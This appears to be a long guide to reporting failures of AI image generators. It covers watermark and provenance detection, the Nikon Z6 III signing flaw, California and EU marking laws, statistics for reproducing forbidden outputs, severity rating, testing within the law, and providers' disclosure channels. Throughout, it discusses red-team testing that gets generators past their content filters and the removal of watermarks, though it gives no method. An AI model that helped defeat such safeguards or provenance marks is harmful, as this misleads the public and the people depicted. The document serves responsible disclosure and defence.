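OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to its images since 2024 and added SynthID in May 2026. Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao now use SynthID too, and Apple is due to follow. On 7 October, Google opened a public detector that covers all these companies except, for now, Apple. Kohli (2026) announced it as a standalone service in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Simons explains that until then, most people had to use Gemini to check for Google's marks and OpenAI's website to check for OpenAI's.

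The new detector can also highlight the parts of an image that carry the watermark. This may help locate an edit if the watermark covers only the altered area, but probably won't if the product redrew the whole photograph.

Simons complains that users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Rijo reports that Google deletes each upload after returning a result but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours, and that it bars bulk queries. A woman checking an intimate fake of herself might reasonably hesitate at those terms. But limits on access have a purpose. Young and colleagues warn that attackers can use a public detector to study a watermark, and they want providers to add safeguards before making one public.

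The evidence on SynthID's durability is mixed. *SynthID-Image* reports better detection and robustness than other systems across a wide range of alterations, but Google DeepMind was testing its own product. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that researchers removed invisible watermarks, including SynthID, in more than half of their tests. The mark will probably survive if a careless forger crops a picture and posts it, but a determined forger may remove it.

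If a watermark disappears after an ordinary crop, it has failed at something it was designed to do, and the reporter can describe the fault openly. Someone who discovers a reliable way to remove the watermark on purpose has found a security vulnerability and should report the details privately so that forgers don't learn the method first.

Social networks are a weak point for Content Credentials. Young and colleagues found that some networks remove the data when a user uploads a picture, and that those that display it do so in "vastly different" ways. Even if a provider signs every picture correctly, few viewers may see the record. A watermark is more likely to survive the upload, but people learn of it only if the network checks for it or they run the picture through a detector themselves.

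Many providers' own detectors also perform poorly. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies that make AI images, video or audio. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of them appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the companies that had one, only one detector correctly identified all the test images from its owner's generator. This is a strict standard, because a detector that missed one image failed just as one that missed most of them did. Each company controls both its generator and its detector, so a reporter can send it the unrecognised image and leave its engineers to find out which is at fault.

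Chatbots are worse for this purpose. Ahmed reports that most chatbots in the Brennan Center's study failed to recognise its fake election pictures, even ones they had generated themselves. The chatbots still failed when the researchers tried again after California's marking law took effect.

A chatbot may judge a picture by what it shows, whereas a detector looks for a provenance mark. A wrong answer from the chatbot is a defect if the company advertises it as a way to check images. If the company offers a separate detector, it could fairly reply that the user asked the wrong tool, though it would be better if the chatbot directed people to the detector.

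Other software looks for traces of AI without relying on any mark. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's private detectors may be about 95 per cent accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. At that rate, a newspaper that checked 200 pictures would get about ten wrong answers. Off-the-shelf detectors do considerably worse, and small edits within a real photograph are harder to detect than most generated pictures. They also point out that people trust a better detector more, so its remaining mistakes do more damage. A detector's result can justify looking for the original photograph, but it's too weak to be the main evidence in a report.

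### The Nikon case

In September 2025, Nikon dealt with a deceptive image almost entirely as a security problem. On 27 August, the company had released software that let its Z6 III camera attach Content Credentials to photographs as it took them. A news agency could then check that a picture came from a camera.

Adam Horshack, a photographer, found he could make the Nikon Z6 III sign pictures it had not taken. He first did this with an image from a camera that lacked the signing feature, and in the following weeks with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. According to Nikon's email to users, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone*, the company confirmed the problem on 4 September, eight days after the release.

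Nikon suspended the service and later revoked every certificate it had issued. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon also apologised to early users and promised a fix. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could to address the flaw quickly.

Reporting the problem as a security flaw suited this case because Nikon had promised something anyone could check, that its signature meant the camera had taken the picture. A single signed picture of the pug was therefore enough to prove a fault, whereas one picture that slips past a filter proves little. Nikon also didn't have to decide whether the picture was satire or whether Horshack had meant to deceive anyone.

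Responsibility was also clear. Nikon made the camera, wrote its software and ran the certificate service, so the report did not have to pass between companies. Nikon could also withdraw the certificates, whereas there is no real way to withdraw a fake photograph that people have already copied. But the withdrawal meant that the credentials on honest photographers' genuine pictures stopped being valid proof too.

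Even so, Nikon could not fully fix the problem alone. Suspending the service stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service. Revoking the certificates should have invalidated those signatures, but the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so Horshack's pictures could still pass. When he forced a tool to check for revocation, the pictures failed. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make that check automatic.

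Similar reports are likely as more cameras sign their pictures. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device cannot support high-confidence results, because its owner may be able to tamper with it. They want camera makers to protect the signing process with secure hardware. The C2PA now certifies products and defines security levels for certificates, so a checking tool could give less weight to a signature from a poorly protected device.

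### What the law requires

Someone filing a report can now sometimes cite a law as well as a provider's promise. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, but an amendment postponed its start to 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025). The state rewrote much of the Act again on 30 September, with immediate effect. It now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Previously, it applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users.

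Providers must embed a hidden mark in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter, as far as technically feasible. The mark must identify the provider and the system's version, give the date and time, and include a unique identifier. Since September, it has also had to indicate whether the system created the content or altered it. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly had described the state's plan as labelling AI content "fake" and much real content "real". An edited photograph fits neither label, so the new distinction is an improvement for cases like Station Road.

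Minor modifications such as cropping, resizing and colour changes are exempt. The exemption covers millions of harmless retouched pictures, but it might also cover a harmful colour change, such as darkening a photograph of a suspect to make him look more menacing.

The September law dropped the duty to offer users a visible mark, so the Brennan Center's October finding that Gemini's pictures no longer had one did not show a breach of this part of California law. Dropping the duty is easy to defend, because Young and colleagues had warned that novices can remove visible marks and forgers can add them to genuine pictures.

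Hidden marks must still be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Microsoft's study criticised an earlier version of that requirement as technically unachievable, and the Waterloo result suggests that this criticism was right. The words "technically feasible" soften the duty but give engineers no definite standard to test against. It is much easier to show that a provider added no mark than that its mark was too weak.

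Each provider must also offer a free tool that lets people check whether its system made or altered a file, though the tool can be another company's. Providers must collect feedback on how well the tool works and use relevant feedback to improve it. Someone who reports a picture that the tool fails to recognise therefore has a legal basis for complaining about the tool itself, although Morrison Foerster describes no duty to reply to them.

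For licensed generators, the Act sets deadlines that resemble those in vulnerability response. Once a provider knows that a licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report what it did. If the licensee fails to do so, the provider must inform the state's attorney general. Providers don't have to investigate their licensees, so a well-documented report from an outsider may be what starts the 72-hour period.

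The 2025 amendment also addresses the loss of marks on social networks. According to Young and colleagues, from January 2027 it will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data, keep it where feasible, and show users any information it contains about whether AI made or substantially altered a picture. From 2028, makers of new cameras will have to offer users the option of provenance data.

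Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that AI generated or manipulated them. This duty also applies only as far as is technically feasible. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported that binding labelling duties for companies that make or use AI would begin on 2 August. Indicator gives 2 December as the deadline for providers to make their content detectable. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported that the marking duty took effect on the day it was published.

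A breach can cost a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's code of practice goes further than the general duty, and Indicator counts 82 companies that signed the relevant section, which commits them to building a detector. A missing mark may break European law if a provider's system made the picture this week, but probably doesn't if the picture is from last spring.

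### Finding where the mark disappeared

Before reporting a missing mark, a reporter should find out where it was lost. She can edit a harmless photograph of her own with the same product, download the result and check it for the mark. She can then post it on the network where the deceptive picture appeared, save the posted copy and check that too.

| What the checks show | What probably failed | Where to send the report |
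|---|---|---|
| The fresh download has no mark. | The product did not add one. | The generator's provider, as a defect |
| The provider's detector finds nothing, but another detector finds the mark. | The provider's detector | The provider, as a defect |
| The download has a mark, but the posted copy does not. | The network removed it, or the mark did not survive processing. | The network, and the provider if a watermark was lost |
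| The network labels a lightly retouched photograph as AI-generated. | The network's display | The network |
| A valid signature states that a camera took an AI-made picture. | The camera or its certificate | The camera's maker, privately |

The test should follow the original steps as closely as possible because, according to OpenAI's help page, coverage can vary with the product, model, export method, file type and date. A picture downloaded from ChatGPT might carry both marks while one exported in another format carries only the watermark, so an engineer who tests the wrong format will miss the problem.

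In the Station Road case, the planner still has the file, which gives the council an advantage that most targets of a deceptive edit lack. If that file carries both marks and the copy in the residents' group carries neither, the generator's engineers probably have nothing to repair. The council can ask the network to correct or remove the post, and can publish the planner's version beside a photograph of the trees taken that morning.

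## Reproducing the failure and rating its severity

If a product never adds a watermark, a reporter can prove the fault with one file. It is harder to prove that a product generates forbidden pictures, because the same request may sometimes produce one and sometimes be refused. An engineer who sees only refusals will probably close the case. The reporter therefore has to explain how to produce the picture and how often to expect it. Someone then has to decide how serious the fault is compared with the others awaiting repair.

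### What to record

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. The name Claude, for example, covers several versions and modes of Anthropic's model, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the reporting systems in the survey collected only the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while one run by MITRE, an American research organisation, had 53. Reporters wanted short forms, but recipients wanted detailed ones. On a short form, the reporter should put the missing details in the description.

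| Detail | Why engineers need it |
|---|---|
| Product and access route | Each product has its own filters, so a request that works in one app may fail in another that uses the same model. |
| Model version and mode | The fast version of ChatGPT made the fake federal memo that the slower version had refused to make. |
| Region and type of account | X blocked some of Grok's functions only in certain countries and limited image generation to subscribers. |
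| Date and time | The provider may have changed a filter since then. Its staff can also use the time to find the request in their records. |
| Exact request | A small change in wording can change the result. Any uploaded photograph and earlier messages in the conversation belong here too. |
| Every attempt and its result | The refusals show how often the safeguard worked. |

If the picture is legal to keep and send, the reporter should attach the original file rather than a screenshot, because the file may carry a provenance mark that identifies the product and the time. She should also say whether she has published the method or is about to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this information was critical for deciding what to handle first, but only Google's and CERT's forms included a question about it.

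### Why one picture is not enough

Image generators use random numbers, so the same request can produce different results. A single screenshot, if genuine, shows that the failure can happen but not how often, since people rarely send in screenshots of refusals.

Suppose a tester asks a generator for a realistic photograph of poll workers tipping ballots into a skip, which the provider's rules forbid. She sends the same prompt 20 times, each in a new conversation, and gets the picture 12 times, an observed rate of 60 per cent. This is only an estimate of the true rate, which is the share she would get if she could repeat the request indefinitely under the same conditions.

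A standard way to do this is the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. For a confidence level of 95 per cent, it keeps every possible true rate *p* that satisfies this condition:

|0.60 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 20)

The left side is the distance between the observed rate and the candidate. The right side is roughly the furthest that chance alone would move the result in 95 out of 100 such tests. If the true rate were 30 per cent, chance could account for a gap of up to about 20 percentage points. The actual gap is 30, so the tester can rule that rate out. If the true rate were 50 per cent, chance could account for about 22 points. The gap is 10, so the tester can't rule out 50 per cent. Solving for the two rates at which the sides are equal gives an interval of about 39 to 78 per cent.

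The tester has shown that the failure can be reproduced, but not that it happens more than half the time. A generator that failed exactly half the time would still produce 12 or more forbidden pictures in about a quarter of tests of 20 pictures. To put the whole confidence interval above 50 per cent, she would need at least 15 forbidden pictures out of 20, or 60 out of 100.

Small tests leave the true success rate even more uncertain. The three successes in ten that Helen Marsh's assistant got from Larkspur, the imaginary generator, are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent. Engineers can also fail to reproduce a real fault by chance. If the true rate is 30 per cent, an engineer who tries three times has a 34 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even after 20 refusals in a row, the true rate could be as high as 16 per cent.

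The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that nothing changes between them. A chat model may respond differently if earlier requests are still in the conversation, so the tester starts a new one each time. The provider might tighten its filter halfway through, or restrict the tester's account for repeatedly requesting forbidden pictures. A sudden run of refusals at the end of the log would be a reason to suspect either.

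The count can also be distorted if the tester tried thirty wordings and reported only the one that did best, because some of its success was probably luck. She should run a fresh set of 20 with that wording and report those results. She also has to decide what counts as forbidden before she looks at the pictures. If the skip in two of her 12 pictures could be a recycling bin, a strict count gives ten. The figure would be more credible if a second person judged the pictures without knowing her count.

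### Whether half is the right threshold

A triage team looking for a ready-made standard might borrow the 50 per cent threshold that OpenAI sets for attacks on AI agents, although it does not apply to images.

The 50 per cent threshold is less exact than it looks, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many attempts to make. If ten successes in 20 attempts are enough, a fault that truly occurs half the time will fall short in 41 per cent of tests. If the researcher has to show that the true rate is above half, 12 successes in 20 are too few.

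A high threshold keeps engineers from spending time on faults they can't reproduce, but this benefit is smaller for image generators. An engineer can rerun a generator in seconds and automate the attempts, so even a failure that takes a persistent forger sixty tries is reproducible.

A better comparison is with the filter's ordinary error rate. Suppose, as before, that a filter misses one forbidden request in a thousand. If a tester chose her wording in advance and got two forbidden pictures in 20 attempts, ordinary errors would produce that result only about once in 5,000 such tests. She has almost certainly found a specific weakness, even though her success rate is only 10 per cent. A provider that knows its filter's error rate could accept such a report as a defect and use the tester's success rate to help judge its severity.

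### What a severity rating should count

The severity rating can determine whether anyone repairs the fault. Microsoft sends engineers only the security faults it rates "important" or "critical", and it does not rate the severity of content reports.

Many security teams score faults from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The rater records how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, and whether it requires special access or a victim's help. The rater then records the damage to the data's confidentiality and integrity and to the system's availability.

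The user who made the picture of Marsh taking banknotes stole no data, altered nothing on Larkspur's computers and left the service running for everyone else. A rater would have to enter "none" for all three kinds of damage, which gives a score of zero however easy the attack was. The original photograph is still intact on the newspaper's website, so counting the fake as a loss of "integrity" would be a stretch. The current version of CVSS also lets raters record a danger to human safety, defined as physical injury. Marsh's injury is to her reputation, and she isn't part of the system that the score describes.

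A severity rating for pictures could be based on the harm to the person shown, how easily others can identify her, how easy the request is, how often it works, how many people it could affect, and whether other providers' products fail in the same way. Academic researchers who advised Longpre and colleagues said that severity assessments must distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society, and the Marsh edit and the skip picture show why.

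| | Marsh taking banknotes | Poll workers and the skip |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the person shown | Serious: it accuses her of a crime | None to the invented workers, but it may mislead voters |
| Identifiability | High: her own face, from a local newspaper | None, unless a sign or caption names a real polling station |
| Ease | One plain sentence and a published photograph | One plain sentence |
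| Repeatability | 3 in 10 (interval 11 to 60 per cent) | 12 in 20 (interval 39 to 78 per cent) |
| Scale | Anyone with a photograph online could be next | One picture could mislead people in many towns |
| Other providers | Unknown until someone tests them | Likely: several generators made scenes of ballot fraud for the Brennan Center |
| Suggested rating | Important | Moderate, rising to important as a vote approaches |

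Rating the harm first, then adjusting the rating up or down a step for the other facts, makes more sense than adding up six scores. If every generator on the market drew a forbidden gory monster on request, the failure would score highly for ease, repeatability and the number of providers affected, even though it hurt nobody. When harm is rated first, the Marsh edit rates higher than the skip picture even though it succeeds half as often, because a user who wants it can try again.

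Another rater who cares most about harm to society could reasonably put the skip picture first, since a false story about ballots could affect a whole election. Marsh is a politician and a newspaper will print her reply, so the same edit of a school secretary might do more lasting damage. But the council votes in four days, which leaves Marsh little time to reply. If the skip picture showed the name of a real polling station, the people who work there could face threats even though their faces don't appear in it.

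An outside reporter mostly has to guess at the scale of the problem. The provider can search its records for similar requests, so it should revise the reporter's estimate. The number of providers affected is also hard to score, because a failure that all generators share is worse for the public, but fixing it at one company achieves less if users can go elsewhere. The number is probably more useful for deciding whom to warn than for setting the rating.

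Some cases are easier to rate. Grok's bikini edits in January would have been rated "critical" under almost any weighting, because the requests were plain, the women were identifiable, and the edited pictures appeared publicly beneath their photographs. For closer cases, the rater should explain each judgement in a sentence, so that a reporter who disagrees can respond to specific reasons. The person in the picture may also know of consequences that an engineer would not guess, such as a custody hearing next week.

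### Testing within the law

No outside tester should test whether a generator will make sexual images of children. In the United States and several other jurisdictions, even an attempt is unlawful, whatever the intent and whether or not it succeeds, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026). British law already prohibits making, possessing or distributing such images, including AI-generated ones, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes this material, pointed out that testers could commit an offence even by creating it inadvertently, and welcomed a proposal to change this (IWF, 2025).

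A tester who generates such an image by accident should stop and contact the authorities. They should not attach the image to a report, because sending it may be a further offence. Few of the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined offered guidance on this. Google's bounty programme directs researchers to the company's separate form for illegal content.

The ban has also kept companies from testing their own models directly. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says most have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, is meant to change that in Britain. It lets a government minister make regulations creating a legal defence for people the minister authorises to test whether technology can make prohibited material. The defence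 could also cover tests for extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults. The regulations may impose conditions and fees, and may make breaking the conditions a crime.

Section 111 protects testers only once regulations have created the defence and the testers have then been authorised. AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations", after consulting experts on how to prevent leaks and protect the researchers' wellbeing. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. A journalist or an ordinary user should assume that the full prohibition still applies.

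Some checks avoid making images. Suriyakumar and colleagues studied adaptors, small files that people share to make an open image model better at a particular subject. They ran each adapted model on random noise without producing a picture, recorded the activity inside its layers at every step, and averaged the records over many runs. They trained a classifier on the averages from adaptors of known origin, then used it to predict whether a new adaptor was harmful.

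The method reliably identified adaptors specialised for child abuse images, which the researchers had accessed through authorised organisations. It could help websites that host such files. But it requires the model's files, so an outsider can't use it on a closed product such as ChatGPT. It also detects adaptors trained for this purpose, not gaps in a commercial generator's filter.

For lawful pictures, a tester should use invented people, or adults who have agreed to the particular edit and to her sending the result to the provider. An invented face may match a real one, so she should run a reverse image search first, as the Michigan researchers did. An unauthorised tester would be wise to avoid sexual images even with a consenting adult, because the generator may return someone who looks under 18. An election test can use an invented town and polling station. If the failure seems to depend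 on a real politician's face, the provider can run that test itself.

A tester can lose her account even if her test is lawful. Microsoft said it would suspend users for persistence, and twenty requests for a forbidden picture look much like that in a log, where her intentions aren't visible. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, call the lack of clear legal protection for good-faith AI research a "significant barrier". Their company, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, has supported exempting such research from US copyright restrictions and urged the Justice Department to give AI researchers the same protection as security researchers. Someone who gets a generator to draw a forbidden picture may not count as a security researcher, because she hasn't necessarily broken into anything.

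*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour that would protect testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. To qualify, a tester would have to show that she had followed published conditions. Her log of requests, dates and results would help her show this, and would also help with the repair. Developers can make the kind of promises that Longpre and Appel recommend without waiting for legislation. In June, Longpre and colleagues still described researchers' liability as a difficult question that better reporting forms would not settle.

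For now, a tester depends largely on what each provider has promised. She should save a dated copy of the provider's testing rules before she starts. If the rules don't clearly cover images, she should ask the provider in writing. If it refuses or doesn't answer, she can send it the exact prompt without running it, and ask its staff to try the prompt twenty times.

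## Filing the report with different providers

Suppose an MP lets a researcher test whether image generators will produce fake pictures of the MP's arrest. The researcher asks one generator for a press photograph of the MP being led to a police car in handcuffs, and gets it in 9 of 20 attempts. She writes up the test with the exact prompt, the dates, the product version and all 20 results. Nobody has posted the pictures, so there is nothing to take down. The researcher wants the company to fix the fault, and her chances depend a good deal on which company it is.

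Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the vulnerability policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36 per cent of the companies had no public reporting channel and only 18 per cent mentioned AI problems. Among companies that make their own models, only 8 per cent had no channel and about half mentioned AI. Harmful output was the AI problem mentioned most often, with 10 policies accepting reports of it and 12 excluding them. Only 3 of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them.

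### Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Google would not accept the MP's picture as a security report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists the theft of sensitive data and "rogue actions" among the flaws Google pays people to report, but Google wants content problems reported through the feedback tools in its products.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who find jailbreaks for a living, tried Google's reporting tools. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, they describe pressing the "thumbs down" button under a response and choosing a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe". Google didn't acknowledge the report or give them a way to track it. They could also report a legal problem, but Google warns that sending that form "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Neither tool let them describe a jailbreak method instead of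 a single response.

They were mostly worried about instructions for weapons, but the lack of a place to describe a method matters just as much in the MP's case. The evidence is a rate over 20 attempts, while the button reports only one picture at a time. The researcher could press it under each of the nine fakes and give Google nine records with the technical context attached, but Google's staff might not realise that they came from one test.

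Microsoft comes closer to what the reporter needs. Its security portal accepts reports about content if she selects "AI derived harm" as the security impact. Microsoft lists 11 categories of content problem, including information integrity and election integrity. Under the rule in force when Shane Jones reported DALL-E 3, Microsoft would have told the reporter to use a feedback channel.

The election category covers content that misrepresents or fabricates information about elections "with the intent of misleading others". The researcher had no such intent, and the generator can't have one, so she should explain what someone trying to mislead voters would get from the same prompt. If no election is near, information integrity is probably the better category, although its definition also refers to an intent to deceive.

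Microsoft classes a content report only as in or out of scope and gives it no severity rating. The company uses severity ratings to decide which security faults its engineers repair, so it is unclear how an accepted report about an image would reach them. Microsoft says that content reports inform its standards and "guide product conversations", but that is not a promise to fix the fault. It concentrates on finished public services, so a fault in an experimental tool may not count. It does not accept reports of child sexual abuse material through the portal and directs people to its in-product tools or its "Report a Concern" form.

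The researcher is also unlikely to be paid. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000 for security faults but lists content problems among the reports that typically earn nothing. Microsoft does ask for the conversation ID, a very useful detail that a Copilot user can get by typing "/id" into the chat.

For a bounty event in February and March 2026, Microsoft asked researchers to press "thumbs down" under the response, enter "MSRC report" with the conversation ID, and then file a full report in the portal. This gave the engineers a technical record and opened a case for the researcher. A company can evidently open a case without losing the context for which Google values its feedback button.

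OpenAI offers two routes for reporting the MP's picture. Anyone can use its content form. The safety bounty from March 2026 is more promising for a repeatable fault, but the researcher would have to argue that her report qualifies, because OpenAI excludes general bypasses of its content policy "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact". It gives rude language and easily found information as examples, which don't cover a realistic photograph of an MP under arrest.

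The programme makes an exception for flaws that open a direct path to user harm and have a discrete remedy. The MP isn't the user, so a strict reader could reject the report, though it would be odd to protect the person who typed the request and not the person in the picture. The researcher should say plainly who would be harmed and how. She should also propose a remedy small enough for an engineer to act on, which rules out a general request to make the model safer. She could suggest extending OpenAI's cartoon rule from election scenes to pictures of politicians being arrested.

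OpenAI's staff may move a report between the safety bounty and the security bounty. The announcement doesn't mention passing reports to the people who handle the content form, so it makes sense to submit that form too and to include each report's reference number, if there is one, in the other.

### The other image companies

At xAI, the researcher's best route is a safety mailbox. xAI's security contact file, valid until June 2026, listed this address for jailbreaks and other "model safety issues" and a HackerOne bounty for security faults. The company has since changed its name, and SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security* lists only the bounty and a mailbox for vulnerabilities. But the bounty rules that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quoted in August still directed model problems to the safety mailbox.

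Barton-Cooper had used that mailbox in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This was only one report, but it suggests that a report about a fake arrest may not get a human reply either. The bounty is a poor substitute because xAI wants a CVSS score with each report, and the fake arrest would score zero.

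Meta limits its bounty for language models to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data, and sends other feedback elsewhere. The minimum award is $500, and Meta warns that a follow-up reply may take some time. Meta promises not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and if somebody else sues them, it will make it known that it authorised the work. But this protection covers security research within the bounty's scope, so someone testing for fake pictures probably can't rely on it.

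Adobe's bug bounty program covers its Firefly image models and pays up to $15,000 for the most serious AI vulnerabilities. The company says it is interested in everything from prompt injection to "model abuse", which might well cover the MP's picture. The researcher should read Adobe's published list of excluded AI problems before she files. If the list excludes the picture, she can report it as abuse instead. Adobe says a moderator reviews all flagged content before the company acts on it.

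Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* forbid users from creating images of real people that could be used to harass or defame them, as a picture of a fake arrest surely could. They add that an input "not being automatically blocked does not necessarily mean that it is allowed". On that reading, the researcher broke the rules nine times, and the filter didn't fail by letting the pictures through.

The reporting tools let a user flag any image for a moderator, who can warn, suspend or block whoever made it. The guidelines don't mention a bounty or a channel for reporting a fault in the generator. They prohibit automation, so the researcher has to run all 20 attempts by hand. They also ask users to delete unsuitable pictures that a prompt produces by accident, which would destroy the evidence.

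Tim Boucher, an independent researcher, found that version 6 of Midjourney sometimes made pictures of naked women when he asked for ordinary scenes, such as photographs of a beach party. He published his findings, and Midjourney banned him, the Daily Dot reported. Boucher said that the company gave no adequate contact details for reporting such problems. Whatever the reason for the ban, it gives other users cause to avoid reporting similar faults.

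Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes the FLUX image models, asks people to send reports to its legal department. Its *Usage Policy* invites reports of violations and of "potential issues that could result in a violation", which includes a repeatable fault that nobody has yet abused. Although these reports go to lawyers, the company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) uses a security engineering term, "vulnerabilities", for weaknesses in its models' safeguards. It reports that outside evaluations found far fewer of them in the FLUX.2 models.

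Rules for reporting a safeguard failure to Runway are hard to find, so it is best to ask its support staff which team handles these reports.

The table shows what the researcher could expect for the fake arrest. A dash means that a term is hard or impossible to find in the company's public rules.

| Provider | Channel | Scope | Reward | Promised reply | Disclosure terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
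| Google | Feedback button in the product | The bounty excludes content problems | None for content; up to $30,000 for other AI flaws | None | — |
| Microsoft | Security portal, as "AI derived harm" | Finished services; includes information and election integrity | Generally none | First reply within one business day, under the portal's general rules | Wait for the fix, or agree a date with Microsoft |
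| OpenAI | Safety bounty and content form | Bounty may accept a direct path to user harm with a discrete remedy | Case by case, up to $7,500 | Content form: confirmation of receipt | — |
| xAI | Safety mailbox | Jailbreaks and other model problems | None offered for model problems; $250 to $20,000 for security faults | — | — |
| Meta | Feedback channels outside the bounty | Bounty covers only privacy and security faults in language models | None for content; at least $500 for a security fault that earns a reward | Bounty: confirmation, then no fixed time | Bounty: allow a reasonable time for repair |
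| Adobe | Bounty if the exclusions permit, otherwise an abuse report | Firefly image models, with listed exclusions | Up to $15,000 for critical AI vulnerabilities | — | — |
| Midjourney | "Report" button, to a moderator | Images and users that break the rules | — | — | — |
| Black Forest Labs | Legal department's mailbox | Violations, and problems that could lead to one | — | — | — |
| Runway | Support staff | — | — | — | — |

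A company may treat reports better than its rules suggest. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had fixed faults caused by malicious instructions to its AI even though its disclosure policy didn't mention AI. Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI suggests that a company may also treat reports worse than its rules suggest. The researcher should therefore ask for a case number and give her planned publication date, whichever channel she uses. If the company doesn't respond, she will still have a record of what it knew and when.

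The researcher should be careful about accepting money on condition of secrecy. OpenAI's private bounty for biological risks puts all prompts, results and communications under a non-disclosure agreement, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. There are good reasons to keep a pathogen recipe secret, but if an image company paid for her report on the fake arrest image under the same terms, she might be unable to warn other companies whose generators make it too, or to tell the MP whether the fault still existed.

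### What the FLARE-AI survey compared

The most detailed comparison of reporting forms is in the FLARE-AI paper, in which Longpre and colleagues examined 12 systems run by AI developers, security organisations and groups that collect AI incidents. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Nine had a way to make the report public, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. Only the AI Incident Database's system gave guidance on child sexual abuse material.

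OpenAI's content form, the one an ordinary person would probably find, was one of three systems that offered no anonymity, public disclosure or guidance on child abuse material. Unlike OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd, it also had no process for coordinating with others. Its 12 to 15 fields covered only 8 of the kinds of information on the researchers' checklist, the fewest of any system. The security form covered 11 with 7 fields.

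The survey is only a partial guide for somebody reporting a fake picture. It covered three AI developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but left out Midjourney, Adobe, Black Forest Labs, Runway, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The researchers looked at OpenAI's Bugcrowd form in September 2025, six months before the company opened its safety bounty. They compared forms, not what happened to the reports, so a company could do well on every row of the comparison without ever fixing anything.

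Somebody could compare the companies' responses by sending each one a report of the same well-documented fault, much as the Michigan researchers did with removal requests on X, and recording who replied, how quickly, and whether the generator changed. For now, the evidence on responses consists mainly of individual accounts.

### How FLARE-AI sends one report to several companies

FLARE-AI opens with questions about harm and bad intent, which it uses to classify a report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The fake arrest would presumably count as a vulnerability, because nobody has circulated the picture but somebody easily could. If somebody posted it on social media, the same fault would become a security incident.

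The reporter then completes the rest of the eight steps. The form shows only the questions that fit the type of report. It requires six answers, but she can fill in up to 30 fields. When she names the product, the form lists the policies that the picture may violate, which would save the researcher a search through nine sets of terms. She rates the harm to individuals separately from the harm to society, which is useful for a picture that could damage both an MP and an election.

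At the end she can download the report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server. The file uses a standard format that other organisations' software can read, so a company could sort it automatically. The form also suggests recipients based on her answers, and she chooses which of them should get the report. A report about one company's model might go to that company, a security coordinator and a public database of AI incidents.

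Few of these recipients are connected yet. The paper describes work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, MITRE and the AI Incident Database, among others, and says that several of the organisations consulted have committed to link their systems to the tool. But at the launch on 1 July, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the tool was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations. For most companies, the researcher would still have to send the file herself.

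The best-documented connection is to the CERT Coordination Center. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can pass into the system that the center already uses for software vulnerabilities. Its experts review each report and, if they think it is warranted, contact the affected developers and the companies that build products on their models. They can also publish a notice and assign the fault a number in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities. It is uncertain whether they would do this for images of a fake arrest, because the catalogue was designed for software faults and the researcher's strongest evidence would be a count of images.

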